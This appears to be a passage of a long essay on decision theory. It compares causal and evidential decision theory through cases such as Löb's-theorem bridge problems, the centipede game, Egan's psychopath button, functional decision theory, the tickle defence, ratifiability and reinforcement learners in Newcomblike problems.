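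The proof that the probabilistic agent won't cross the bridge also fails for a CDT agent. It relies on the inference that if PA proves B, the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10", then the agent expects −10 from crossing. A CDT agent does not have to draw this inference. From a proof of B, it can predict that it will not both cross and have sound logic, but this leaves open what crossing would do if its logic is sound. The agent still gives sound logic a probability of 0.99, and crossing in that state is still worth 10. Unless the chicken rule applies first, the agent crosses because crossing has the higher value, the troll does nothing, and B is false. So B no longer follows from the assumption that PA proves it, and Löb's theorem can't be applied.

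This does not help against the troll that punishes any crossing made despite a proof of B. The existence of the proof is then a background state in which crossing does cause the explosion, so an agent that is sure the proof exists should not cross.

### Forecasting one's own later acts

CDT does not require an agent to assume that it will behave well later. Procrastinate can use her record of three reviews out of twenty, and agreeing is worth 1.5 to her under either kind of supposition. But she can't lower that figure further on the ground that agreeing would show that she is even lazier than her record suggests.

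She can, however, count any effect her present act has on her later acts. Suppose a woman gave up gambling a month ago, and friends invite her to a poker evening. Her resolve is equally likely to be firm or weak. The table gives invented probabilities that she goes back to regular gambling.

| | Firm | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Plays tonight | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Stays at home | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Playing raises the risk of relapse by ten percentage points in both columns, because it revives the habit. Suppose also that 80% of weak people and 20% of firm people accept such invitations. The relapse rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 among those who accept and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30 among those who stay at home.

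Playing causes only 10 of the 40 points of difference. The other 30 appear because weak people are more likely to accept. Suppose the evening has a utility of 2 and a relapse has a utility of −10. EDT counts an expected loss of 4 against the evening and recommends staying at home, while CDT counts a loss of 1 and recommends going. She may feel that EDT gives the wiser advice, perhaps because in real life it is hard to know how much of a correlation is causal. If she thought the evening itself raised the risk by more than 20 points, CDT would also recommend staying at home.

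### A friend who can see the hidden state

People easily confuse controlling their beliefs with controlling the facts. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* illustrates this with two boxes that always contain the same amount of money. Both contain $100 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take the left box, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right one. EDT values the left box at $100 and the right box at $10, although you would get the same amount from either.

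Gallow suggests imagining that a friend is choosing and you can see into the boxes. Whatever you see, you have no reason to care which box your friend takes. If your friend follows EDT, he will pay up to $90 for the left box, and from your point of view he is wasting the money. Gallow accepts that not everyone will draw the causal conclusion from this.

At the bridge, a friend who knew whether the agent's logic was sound would tell it to cross and collect 10 if it was, and to stay and avoid losing 10 if it wasn't. The agent doesn't know which advice it would get, so it weights the gain by 0.99 and the loss by 0.01, which again gives 9.8. The onlooker who sees it start to cross and expects an explosion knows less than the friend, because he has to guess from the act whether the logic is sound.

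An agent that borrows the onlooker's inference can lose a great deal of money. In a case called Evidential Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its code, finds out whether there is a scandal. He then asks the agent for $100 million in two situations only:

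- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay;
- there is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

His message explains the arrangement, so an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays. Anyone who saw it pay could correctly infer that there was no scandal, but the payment did nothing to prevent one.

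An agent that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal. It loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, or $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses gets the message only when the scandal is real, and it loses $0.6 million on average.

### A short centipede game

Game theorists have argued for decades about what to infer from a move that a rational player would not make. Their usual example is the centipede game, from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). Two players take turns, and each can stop the game or let it go on. The shortest useful version has three moves. Ann makes the first and third, and Bob makes the second. The payoffs below follow the pattern in Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998).

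| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At move 3 Ann prefers 4 to 3, so she would stop. Bob can foresee this, and at move 2 he prefers 4 to 3, so he would stop. Ann can foresee that too, and at move 1 she prefers 2 to 1, so she stops at once. Both players would have done better if the game had reached move 3.

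The difficulty is that Ann stops because of what would happen if she went on. But if she went on, Bob would have just seen her do something that the argument calls irrational, and his forecast that she will stop at move 3 assumes that she is rational. Let p be the probability he gives to her going on again at move 3. Then going on is worth

6 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 + 3p

to him, and stopping is worth 4. He should go on if p is above one third.

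In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed treating an unexpected move as a slip, as if the player's hand had trembled. The model assumes that slips are unlikely and independent of each other, even when the same player makes them, so Bob can't infer anything about Ann's later moves from her first. If Ann slips 1% of the time, then p is 0.01 even after she has slipped once. Going on is worth 3.03 to Bob, so he stops, as backward induction predicts.

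That is a strong assumption to make about another person. Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, distinguishes two kinds of independence. An observer can treat Ann's choices as no evidence about what a different player will do and still learn from them about Ann herself if she moves more than once. Bob is in this situation in the three-move game.

Binmore attacked backward induction on these grounds in 1987, arguing that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies once someone had left the expected path. He later wrote that he believed this claim was generally accepted. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden made a related attack on the argument for repeated games, in which two players who could cooperate for many rounds are supposed to betray each other from the start. According to *Decision-making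 and the backward induction argument* (1999), they held that the argument needs the players to believe they will still be rational in later rounds, and that nothing justifies this belief. The paper tries to rescue the argument with the weaker premise that the players do not believe they will be irrational later.

The weaker premise is close to what a CDT agent needs at the bridge. The agent can be uncertain that it will reason well, as long as merely considering an act doesn't lead it to believe that it will reason badly.

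Bob has several explanations to choose from. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out that he might doubt Ann's rationality, but that he might instead doubt whether she believes that he is rational. These doubts lead to different moves. If Ann is reckless, she will probably go on at move 3, and he should go on now. If she is perfectly rational and was gambling that he is a fool, she will stop at move 3, and he should stop now. Whichever explanation is right, as Pacuit and Roy observe of a similar game, the players' rationality was not common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

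### When looking irrational pays

If Bob takes going on as a sign of recklessness, a careful Ann can exploit him. Suppose 5% of the people who play Ann's part are reckless and always go on. The rest are careful and always stop at move 3 if they get there.

If careful players never go on at move 1, anyone who does is reckless, so p is 1 and Bob goes on. But a careful Ann who foresees this will also go on, since she can then take 4 at move 3 instead of 2 at move 1. If all careful players do this, p drops to 0.05, Bob stops, and each of them gets 1.

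So neither policy is self-consistent. Play is self-consistent only if careful players go on with probability 2/19, or about 0.105, and Bob goes on with probability one third. Then p is exactly one third, which leaves Bob indifferent. Going on at move 1 is worth (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2 to Ann, so she is indifferent too. The queen sacrifice had two self-consistent answers because a player gains nothing by looking unskilled. Here a player gains 2 by looking reckless to Bob, so careful players imitate the reckless ones until going on is much weaker evidence of recklessness.

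At move 1, Ann has to forecast both Bob's choice and her own choice at move 3. Bob will see her first move, so it affects what he believes and therefore what he does. A CDT agent has to take this into account, and she should go on if she thinks there is more than a one-third chance that Bob will go on too. But her first move does not affect her own later preference. At move 3 she will face a choice between 4 and 3, and she will still prefer 4. If she thought, "Only irrational players go on, so I would go on again at move 3 and get 3", she would be making the disputed inference.

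Bob can therefore justifiably reason about Ann in a way that she cannot reason about herself. Selten's assumption that slips are independent is right for Ann's forecast about herself, but it rules out an inference Bob may have good reason to make.

### Aumann's defence

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game where everyone sees every earlier move, they reach the backward-induction outcome. His condition covers what players would do even at points they know the game will never reach. Samet (2005), in *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, explains that players in this model stay on the backward-induction path because each knows that if he left it, everyone would follow backward induction from the next point onwards. Binmore disputes that they would know this.

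Aumann considered the objection unsound, and in 1998 he also showed that the centipede game can do without the disputed "would". His second proof assumes only that players choose rationally at the points that the game actually reaches, and that this is common knowledge at the start. In the three-move game it goes roughly like this:

1. If the game reaches move 3, Ann stops there, because 4 is more than 3.
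2. Suppose that the game does reach move 3. Then at move 2 Bob knew that Ann was about to stop and leave him with 3, and he went on although stopping would have given him 4. That was irrational, so the game does not reach move 3.
3. Suppose that the game reaches move 2. Then at move 1 Ann knew that Bob was about to stop and leave her with 1, and she went on although stopping would have given her 2. That was irrational too.
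4. So Ann stops at move 1.

The proof works backwards from the last point that the game can reach and shows that the game should have ended one move earlier. It doesn't cover what anyone would think after an irrational move. If Ann goes on, its assumption has already failed, so Bob can't use the proof to choose his move. The theorem is useful to someone who knows the players and wants to predict the game. Aumann also notes that in other games this weaker assumption does not guarantee the backward-induction outcome.

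### News and causal what-ifs

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker traced much of the confusion to two uses of "if". Most people accept "If Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else did", because the play exists and somebody must have written it, but they reject "If Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, someone else would have". The first sentence is about what to believe on learning that Shakespeare did not write the play, while the second is about how history would have gone if he had not written it.

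Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, applied this distinction to players reasoning about moves they know nobody will make. Suppose two players choose in separate rooms. Neither can influence the other, so if one had chosen differently, the other would still have made the same choice. Some game theorists also require that learning one player's choice tell a third party nothing about the other's. Stalnaker thinks that, as a general rule, only someone who confused causal with evidential reasoning would have a motive for this requirement. If both players had the same teacher, for example, one player's caution would be good evidence that the other was cautious too.

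Stalnaker's models give each player a set of beliefs and a policy for revising them. The policy ranks the possibilities that the player has ruled out, which determines what he will believe if he turns out to be wrong. Before the game, Bob may be certain that Ann is rational and will stop. When she goes on, he adopts the possibility he had ranked next. If that is "her hand slipped", he expects her to stop at move 3, but if it is "she is reckless", he expects her to go on. His initial certainty that she is rational is compatible with either ranking. This agrees with Binmore's argument in *Rationality and backward induction* (1997) that the right way to read these conditionals depends on context that the formal models leave out.

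It also explains how Aumann could prove his theorem while Stalnaker proved that the same condition, as he understood it, does not lead to backward induction. Both results are correct on their own assumptions, but Aumann and Stalnaker mean different things by saying that a player would choose rationally at a point the game never reaches. Aumann means that the choice would be rational given the player's actual beliefs. Stalnaker allows that reaching the point may change those beliefs, and requires the choice to be rational given the new ones.

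The game theorists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole had written that events with probability zero matter in games but are irrelevant when someone decides alone. Stalnaker thought this difference was an accident of how game theory and decision theory are formulated. The example of the agent that takes the five-dollar bill supports him, because the agent has no opponent and its whole mistake is about an act it will not do.

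### The Psychopath Button

An agent that ignores what an act would reveal about itself may do something that looks suicidal. The philosopher Andy Egan published the best-known case in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. He would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

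Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10 if he survives, his own death at −100, and leaving the button alone at 0. Suppose also that among 10,000 people like him, 100 are psychopaths, and 95 of them would press the button. Only 5 of the other 9,900 would press it.

Before he decides, Paul's chance of being a psychopath is 0.01. Pressing doesn't change it, so:

U(press) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9

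The news that he presses raises it to 95/100, so:

V(press) = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.5

According to CDT, Paul should press the button, although 95% of the people who press it die. Most readers think he should leave it alone. This is awkward for anyone who liked the causal answer in the bridge case, because the same calculation, with slightly different stakes, gave both 8.9 and 9.8.

Defenders of CDT have replied in several ways. One is to say that Paul's probability of 0.01 is out of date. As he becomes inclined to press, he learns something about himself. CDT lets him use anything that he has already observed, as it let the chess player use the fact that a flashy attack appealed to her. If q is his current probability of being a psychopath, pressing is worth

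10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q

and this is negative once q is above 1/11. On the figures above, q gets that high when Paul becomes about 9.5% confident that he will press. He then has reason to stop, and stopping makes him more confident that he is no psychopath, which gives him reason to press again. His deliberation may never settle on either act.

A critic can make this reply harder to use by stipulating that nearly everyone wants psychopaths dead but only psychopaths would press the button. Paul's desire is then no evidence that he is a psychopath, though a decision to press would be. But if he has decided to press and his hand has not yet moved, CDT recommends that he reverse the decision.

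*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* charges that Egan switches to an inconsistent description of the case halfway through. CDT evaluates pressing the button for a man who is probably not a psychopath, but Egan condemns its advice by considering a man who probably is one. The paper concedes that CDT can recommend an unratifiable act, one that looks worse as soon as the agent has decided on it, and regards this as a problem about intentions.

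Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, denies that the button raises anything new. If the older cases modelled on Newcomb's Problem do not refute CDT, he argues, then neither do Egan's. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if one view of what an agent's options are is combined with a popular account of intentions. We therefore have to settle what Paul is choosing between before blaming CDT for its advice. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends CDT, as its title suggests, but reports that cases like Egan's led many philosophers to modify or reject it.

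The causal answer has a stronger case at the bridge than at the button. When Paul decides to press, his decision is evidence that he is a psychopath, whatever his reason was. When the agent decides to cross because U(cross) is 9.8, its decision is not evidence that its logic is unsound, because an agent with sound logic would have decided the same. It can look back on its decision and still think that crossing is worth about 9.8. The evidence about Paul comes from how often psychopaths and other people press, and those frequencies would be the same if he had never thought about the button. At the bridge, crossing is evidence of unsound logic only for an agent that would refuse to cross if its logic were sound.

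So someone could think that Paul should leave the button alone and that the agent should cross. CDT as usually stated does not give both answers, because it uses the same formula in both cases. A theory that gave both would need a rule that distinguishes between the two sources of evidence.

### The same program with another output

Stalnaker pointed out that if all certainty is treated as infallible knowledge, Bob can be certain that Ann is rational only if her rationality is a necessary truth. That is absurd for a person, but the output of a program with known code and a known input is a necessary truth, like the sum of two numbers. Asking what would happen if the program did something else therefore means supposing a contradiction.

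Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions counterpossibles. Some of them seem to make sense. Computer scientists believe that certain problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find, and most encryption depends on this. We can explain how internet security would collapse if the belief were false, and the explanation would still seem right after someone had proved the belief true. But supposing it false would then contradict the proof, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so we could equally derive that internet security would improve.

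The simplest agent at the bridge shows what has to give way. It crosses if and only if PA proves "if the agent crosses, U = 10". In fact PA is consistent and has no such proof, so the program outputs "stay". Now suppose that it outputs "cross". There are two ways to adjust everything else:

- Keep the program's rule. Then PA must have the proof, which makes PA inconsistent, and the bridge blows up.
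- Keep the facts about PA. Then the program has crossed without the proof that its rule requires, and the bridge holds.

A causal reasoner holds the facts about PA fixed when she supposes a different act, since this amounts to cutting the arrow from the proof search to the act. She can add that supposing a different act in a deterministic world always involves a small miracle, for people as well as for programs. But the miracle in this case breaks a law of logic, not a law of physics as it would in a person's brain.

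Even a committed defender of CDT has to say more than "hold the past fixed". In one of Gallow's cases, it is Christmas Eve and there are two presents, one for you and one for your sister. You know that one holds a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that the present you put it on will be the one with the toy. Suppose you put it on your own. If you hold the oracle's announcement fixed, because it came before your choice, then your sister would have got the toy if you had put the sticker on her present instead. Gallow rejects this, since the sticker does not move toys. He imagines the choice as no longer depending on its past and works out what else would change. On this reading, the toy stays where it is and the announcement changes, even though the oracle made it before you chose.

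An agent that holds the wrong things fixed can end up with a worse outcome. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one deterministic program. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent compares its options while holding its copy's act fixed. If it gives probability p to the copy's cooperating, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. The agent's calculation includes outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, but no possible run of the program produces them.

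CDT agents can also be blackmailed. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both him and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus, which he would not have done to an agent that would refuse to pay.

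These losses led to the idea that an agent should suppose a change in the output of its decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops this idea into a rival to both CDT and EDT. The agent asks what would happen if "this very decision process produced a different conclusion". An accurate prediction of the agent matches what the agent does, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to the same sum. In Newcomb's Problem the agent therefore takes one box. The lesion in the Smoking Lesion doesn't calculate what the agent will do, so the agent treats it as fixed and smokes.

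Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion by asking which binding promises a CDT agent would make in advance. The agent would promise to take only one box, because that would cause the predictor to fill it, but would not promise to avoid smoking, because that would not protect against cancer. By this test, the inconsistency of PA seems to resemble the lesion, since no promise could make PA consistent. This suggests, but does not establish, that a functional agent would cross the bridge, because the agent's output is also logically connected to what PA proves. We still have to specify which of these connections to drop when supposing a given output.

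Soares and Fallenstein tried to draw a diagram for this, with a single node for the agent's procedure and arrows to everything that runs it. The first obstacle is recognising the procedure, which may appear elsewhere in another programming language or in a form that hides what it is. An opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise needs another node for the source of randomness. Drawing the diagram also requires specifying how a change to one mathematical fact affects others. If the agent's procedure outputs a different act, a program that explicitly copies it will too, but it is unclear what happens to a program that merely tends to reach the same answers by a different method. Soares and Fallenstein say that a satisfactory general method for drawing such diagrams may not exist.

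The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this difficulty counts against the whole approach. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime, only to derive a contradiction and reject the supposition. An agent that supposes a false output while staying certain of the axioms of arithmetic will also violate the laws of probability, because the axioms imply a different output. And if a program gives different answers to two problems, nobody has said whether supposing a different answer to the first should leave the answer to the second unchanged.

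Schwarz asks why the agent does not instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Such agents exist, or could exist, so no law of logic has to break. But an agent might cross the bridge because its logic is broken or because it has judged the risk worth taking, and the supposition does not determine which of these agents to imagine being.

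## Evidentialist replies: knowing why one acts

An evidentialist can specify which agent to imagine, because evidential supposition adds the act to everything the agent already believes, usually including something about why it would act. A chess player who has just calculated a forced mate supposes "I sacrifice my queen, having seen the mate", which is much better news than "I sacrifice my queen" alone.

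Evidentialists have a motive for seeking a reply in the agent's knowledge of why she acts instead of switching to CDT. Under EDT, an act's value is its desirability. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that defenders of CDT must hold that a rational agent sometimes chooses an undesirable act when a more desirable one is available.

### The tickle defence

The best-known evidentialist reply is the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with a version of Newcomb's Problem in which you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have noticed whether the tickle is there, your choice tells you nothing more about the box. With T for what you have noticed:

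P(million | one box, T) = P(million | both boxes, T) = P(million | T)

EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

Real decisions rarely come with a tickle in the finger, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a sophisticated agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always serves as a substitute. He called this knowledge a metatickle.

1. Some hidden cause, such as a lesion, makes both the act and the bad outcome more likely.
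2. In a rational agent, the hidden cause can produce the act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. So the act tells her nothing about the hidden cause that she doesn't know already.

Jeffrey gave a version of this reply that doesn't mention a hidden cause. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, so by then she can't learn anything from her choice that she hasn't already learned from those beliefs and desires.

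In the queen sacrifice example, the hidden cause is the player's form, which she is assumed not to know. An evidentialist can object that she would know it. She has seen the mate and is comparing the two moves, and careless players do neither. She can infer that she is on form, so V(sacrifice) is 0.95 and she sacrifices.

The defence still works if off-form players sometimes imagine a mate. Suppose on-form players always see the mate in this position, and off-form players think they see it 20% of the time. The probability that a player who seems to see it is on form is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.02), or about 0.98, and the sacrifice is worth about 0.93. This assumes that both kinds of player are equally likely to act on what they seem to see.

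That assumption fails under the bad convention, in which on-form players see the mate but still do not sacrifice. A player who knows that she is on form, and that on-form players never sacrifice, gives the sacrifice a probability of zero, so its value is undefined. Suppose that one on-form player in a thousand sacrifices because her hand slips. If the slip does not affect her later play, the sacrifice is again worth 0.95. But if hands slip only during a lapse of concentration that also spoils the next few moves, the sacrifice is bad news again, even for a player who knows that she began the game on form. The tickle defence therefore works only if an innocent explanation of the act is available.

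### Agents that do not know their own minds

Step 3 of Eells's argument is the easiest to attack. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* that people are unreliable judges of their own beliefs, desires and options. Nobody can feel the difference between a confidence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358, and a person in a sudden crisis may not know what she wants.

This ignorance can cost an agent money. In one of their examples, Jane is 50% confident that it will rain, but only 50% confident that her confidence is 50%. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her confidence in rain is not 50% and costs her $1 if it is. The bet looks favourable to her, so she takes it, but she is certain to lose because her confidence is in fact 50%.

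Isaacs and Levinstein propose that an agent should maximise expected utility conditional on the beliefs, utilities and options she really has, even if she is unsure what they are. They call such a theory self-confident, and it can be evidential or causal. If only on-form players have beliefs like our chess player's, the self-confident evidential value of the sacrifice is 0.95 whether or not she recognises those beliefs as hers. The drawback is that she may be unable to tell what the theory recommends, though Isaacs and Levinstein reply that every decision theory is sometimes hard to follow.

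Eells applied the complaint about self-knowledge to the Smoking Lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, agree with him that the problem is contrived, because the smoker has to choose without knowing her own desires. They add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation has to come from people who decide in some other way, and the smoker has to be unaware that she differs from them. Similarly, in the chess example, the careless players' failed sacrifices are a poor guide for someone who knows that she isn't choosing as they do.

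Some hidden causes may bypass the agent's reasons. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, which defends evidential reasoning in a related problem, concedes that the tickle defence does not apply to the standard medical version of what it calls Solomon's Problem.

*Egan and Agents* offers evidentialists a test that does not require the agent to know her motives. She considers a feature of the situation that matters to her and that her act is evidence of but does not cause, and compares her options under each hypothesis about that feature. Smoking comes out better whether or not the smoker has the lesion, so the evidence from her act was misleading her. The test helps the chess player less, because the sacrifice is better if she is on form and worse if she is off form. She still has to decide how likely each hypothesis is, and that was the original point of dispute.

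### When self-knowledge is not enough

Even perfect self-knowledge doesn't help an EDT agent if something other than her motives links the act to the bad news. The trading agent that pays an honest blackmailer for good news about a scandal may know exactly why it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case with a letter about termites, and note that an EDT agent pays even if she knows she is going to pay. She refuses only if she is so certain of refusing that she can't suppose paying. They cite the philosopher James Joyce's objection that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it reliably does well only when someone else has first worked out the best act and convinced the agent that she will choose it.

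Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, get a similar result without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. It is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice whenever he sees red.

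He now sees red. If he is someone who refuses, the probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, he has to consider that this may be the second round:

- If he saw red in the first round, he rigged the light, the second flash means nothing, and the probability of torture is 0.9.
- If he saw green in the first round, one green and one red flash cancel out, and the probability is 0.5.

So if he pays, his probability of torture is between 0.5 and 0.9, and under EDT he should pay the dollar, even though paying does nothing to protect him. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the calculation is disputable, because on one view about evidence and memory loss, paying would not lower the probability at all.

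Eells relied on further deliberation to correct bad inferences. His agent calculates the value of each act, notices which one she is inclined towards, treats that as information, and recalculates until nothing changes. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes a man for whom this makes things worse. He wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the cinema has sold out. He also believes that whenever there is popcorn, the word flashes on the screen too quickly for him to notice, and that if he goes to the lobby, the signal has almost certainly influenced him.

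To put invented numbers on this, suppose that on 20 evenings in 1,000 there is popcorn, and he goes on 19 of them. On the other 980 he goes once. Finding popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, and staying in his seat about 0. Then:

V(go) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9
U(go) = 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (−10) = −9.6

EDT favours going. When he notices that he is inclined to go, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn, which makes him more inclined to go. He ends up almost certain that there is popcorn, although he has learned nothing about the lobby. His reasoning is circular in the same way as the chess player's, except that it leads to optimism instead of pessimism.

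Sobel thinks it is clear that no version of Eells's defence can work here. An evidentialist might answer that the man knows his inclination came from a calculation and not from the signal on the screen, so the inclination is not evidence that there is popcorn. But he can't detect the signal, so he may be unable to tell whether it influenced his inclination. The defence therefore depends again on how well he knows his own motives.

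According to Huttegger, Brian Skyrms showed that this kind of deliberation does not reliably bring EDT into line with CDT, even under Eells and Jeffrey's shared assumptions. Huttegger drops one of those assumptions and finds that the two theories agree much more widely. In his models they conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective, so cases involving slips and malfunctions remain open.

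### Choices that survive being made

Jeffrey also tried changing the rule. He called an option ratifiable if, on the hypothesis that the agent will finally choose it, it is at least as desirable as every alternative. This requires treating the decision and the act as separate events, since the agent has to suppose that she decides on one thing and then does another. Writing V(b | decide a) for the value of doing b given a decision to do a, an option a is ratifiable if

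V(a | decide a) ≥ V(b | decide a) for every alternative b

Jeffrey's example was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each prisoner expects the other to decide as he does. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Ordinary EDT recommends silence, because −1 is better than −4. Suppose the prisoner has decided to stay silent. The other prisoner is then almost certainly silent too, and confessing would be better, with a payoff of 0 instead of −1. So silence is not ratifiable. If he has decided to confess, the other almost certainly confesses too, and confessing is better than silence, with a payoff of −4 instead of −10. So confessing is ratifiable, and CDT also recommends it.

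The result depends on what could stop a prisoner from doing what he has decided. Jeffrey assumed that if one prisoner failed to carry out his decision, this would be no evidence about the other. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever stopped one of them from confessing would probably stop the other too. If a prisoner supposes that he has decided to confess, silence is then worth −1 and confessing −4, so confessing is no longer ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoner should confess, and by 1983 he had given up the view that the ratifiable acts are the right ones. Sobel doubts that the variant is plausible, since it requires something like a stroke that would affect both prisoners or neither. He prefers the popcorn case as an objection, because there going is ratifiable and staying is not.

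For the chess player, whether declining is ratifiable depends on what it would indicate about her form if her hand slipped and she sacrificed by accident. Suppose that on-form players decline the sacrifice and she has decided to decline. She is then on form with probability 0.9/0.97, or about 0.93. If a slip would be no sign of poor form, sacrificing by accident would be worth about 0.89, more than the 0.60 of the quiet move, so declining is not ratifiable. If only off-form players slip, it would be worth 0.10, and declining is ratifiable. Sacrificing is also ratifiable if she takes her own choice to be typical of on-form players, because deciding to sacrifice then makes the move worth about 0.92.

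*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) has a simpler example. Two players each choose a or b, using the same policy, which sets the probability of each act. They get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. If their policy is always to choose a, then a is worth 2 and b nothing. If it is always to choose b, then b is worth 1 and a nothing. Both policies are ratifiable, and so is choosing a one third of the time. The ratifiability test compares each act with the alternatives while holding the decision fixed. It never compares one decision with another, so it can't show that always choosing a is twice as good as always choosing b.

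Sometimes no definite choice is ratifiable. In the story Death in Damascus, a man learns that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Whichever city he decides on, the other looks better. Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of ratifiability partly because it can forbid every option in this way.

### What a learner can settle on

Ratifiability can also result from a certain kind of learning, even if nobody adopts it as a rule. Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learners that estimate the reward for each act, in settings where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as on the act it takes. In their motivating example, other drivers may cut in front of self-driving cars that they know to be cautious, so the results of driving cautiously today depend partly on how such cars usually drive.

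Their theorem assumes that in the long run the learner almost always takes an act with the highest estimated value, and that if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy. If such a learner's policy converges, the resulting policy is ratifiable in every situation that the learner meets infinitely often. If it were not ratifiable, some act that the learner still takes would be worse than another available act, its estimates would come to reflect this, and it would change its policy.

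A ratifiable policy can be worse than one that isn't ratifiable. In one version of Newcomb's Problem, a learner that takes one box with probability p gets 10p on average when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Taking both is better by 5 whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5. Always taking one box would earn 10, but the learner can't converge to that policy.

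The theorem does not guarantee convergence either. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't settle in Death in Damascus, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. If a learner stops exploring, its policy only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy of always doing the same thing meets this condition, so a chess player who always declined the sacrifice and never experimented could keep declining it.

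Experiments would help her only if she kept track of why she made each move. Suppose that a random device makes her sacrifice in 1% of these positions, whatever her form, and that otherwise she sacrifices only through carelessness, in 30% of the positions she reaches on off-form days. She wins about 29% of the games in which she sacrifices, so if she counts them all together, she concludes that the move is bad. When the device chose the sacrifice, she wins 86.5%, which is the causal value. Recording her reasons lets her separate the effect of the sacrifice from the effect of her form, as the tickle defence was supposed to let her do when deliberating.

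### The agent that takes one dollar

Knowing oneself better can also make the disputed inference harder to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares give a precise version of the earlier example, in which a cosmic ray might have damaged an agent's circuits. Their agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny probability of making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

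Suppose that she almost always takes $1, and knows it. Then if she takes $100, a ray has almost certainly struck her, so

V($100) = 100 − 1,000 = −900
V($1) ≈ 1

She takes the $1. Her belief is accurate, since she takes $100 only when a ray strikes, and then she loses $900. As before, the opposite habit is self-consistent too, since an agent who almost always takes $100 values the $1 at −999. A CDT agent takes the $100 whatever she believes about her habits, because her choice doesn't affect whether a ray strikes.

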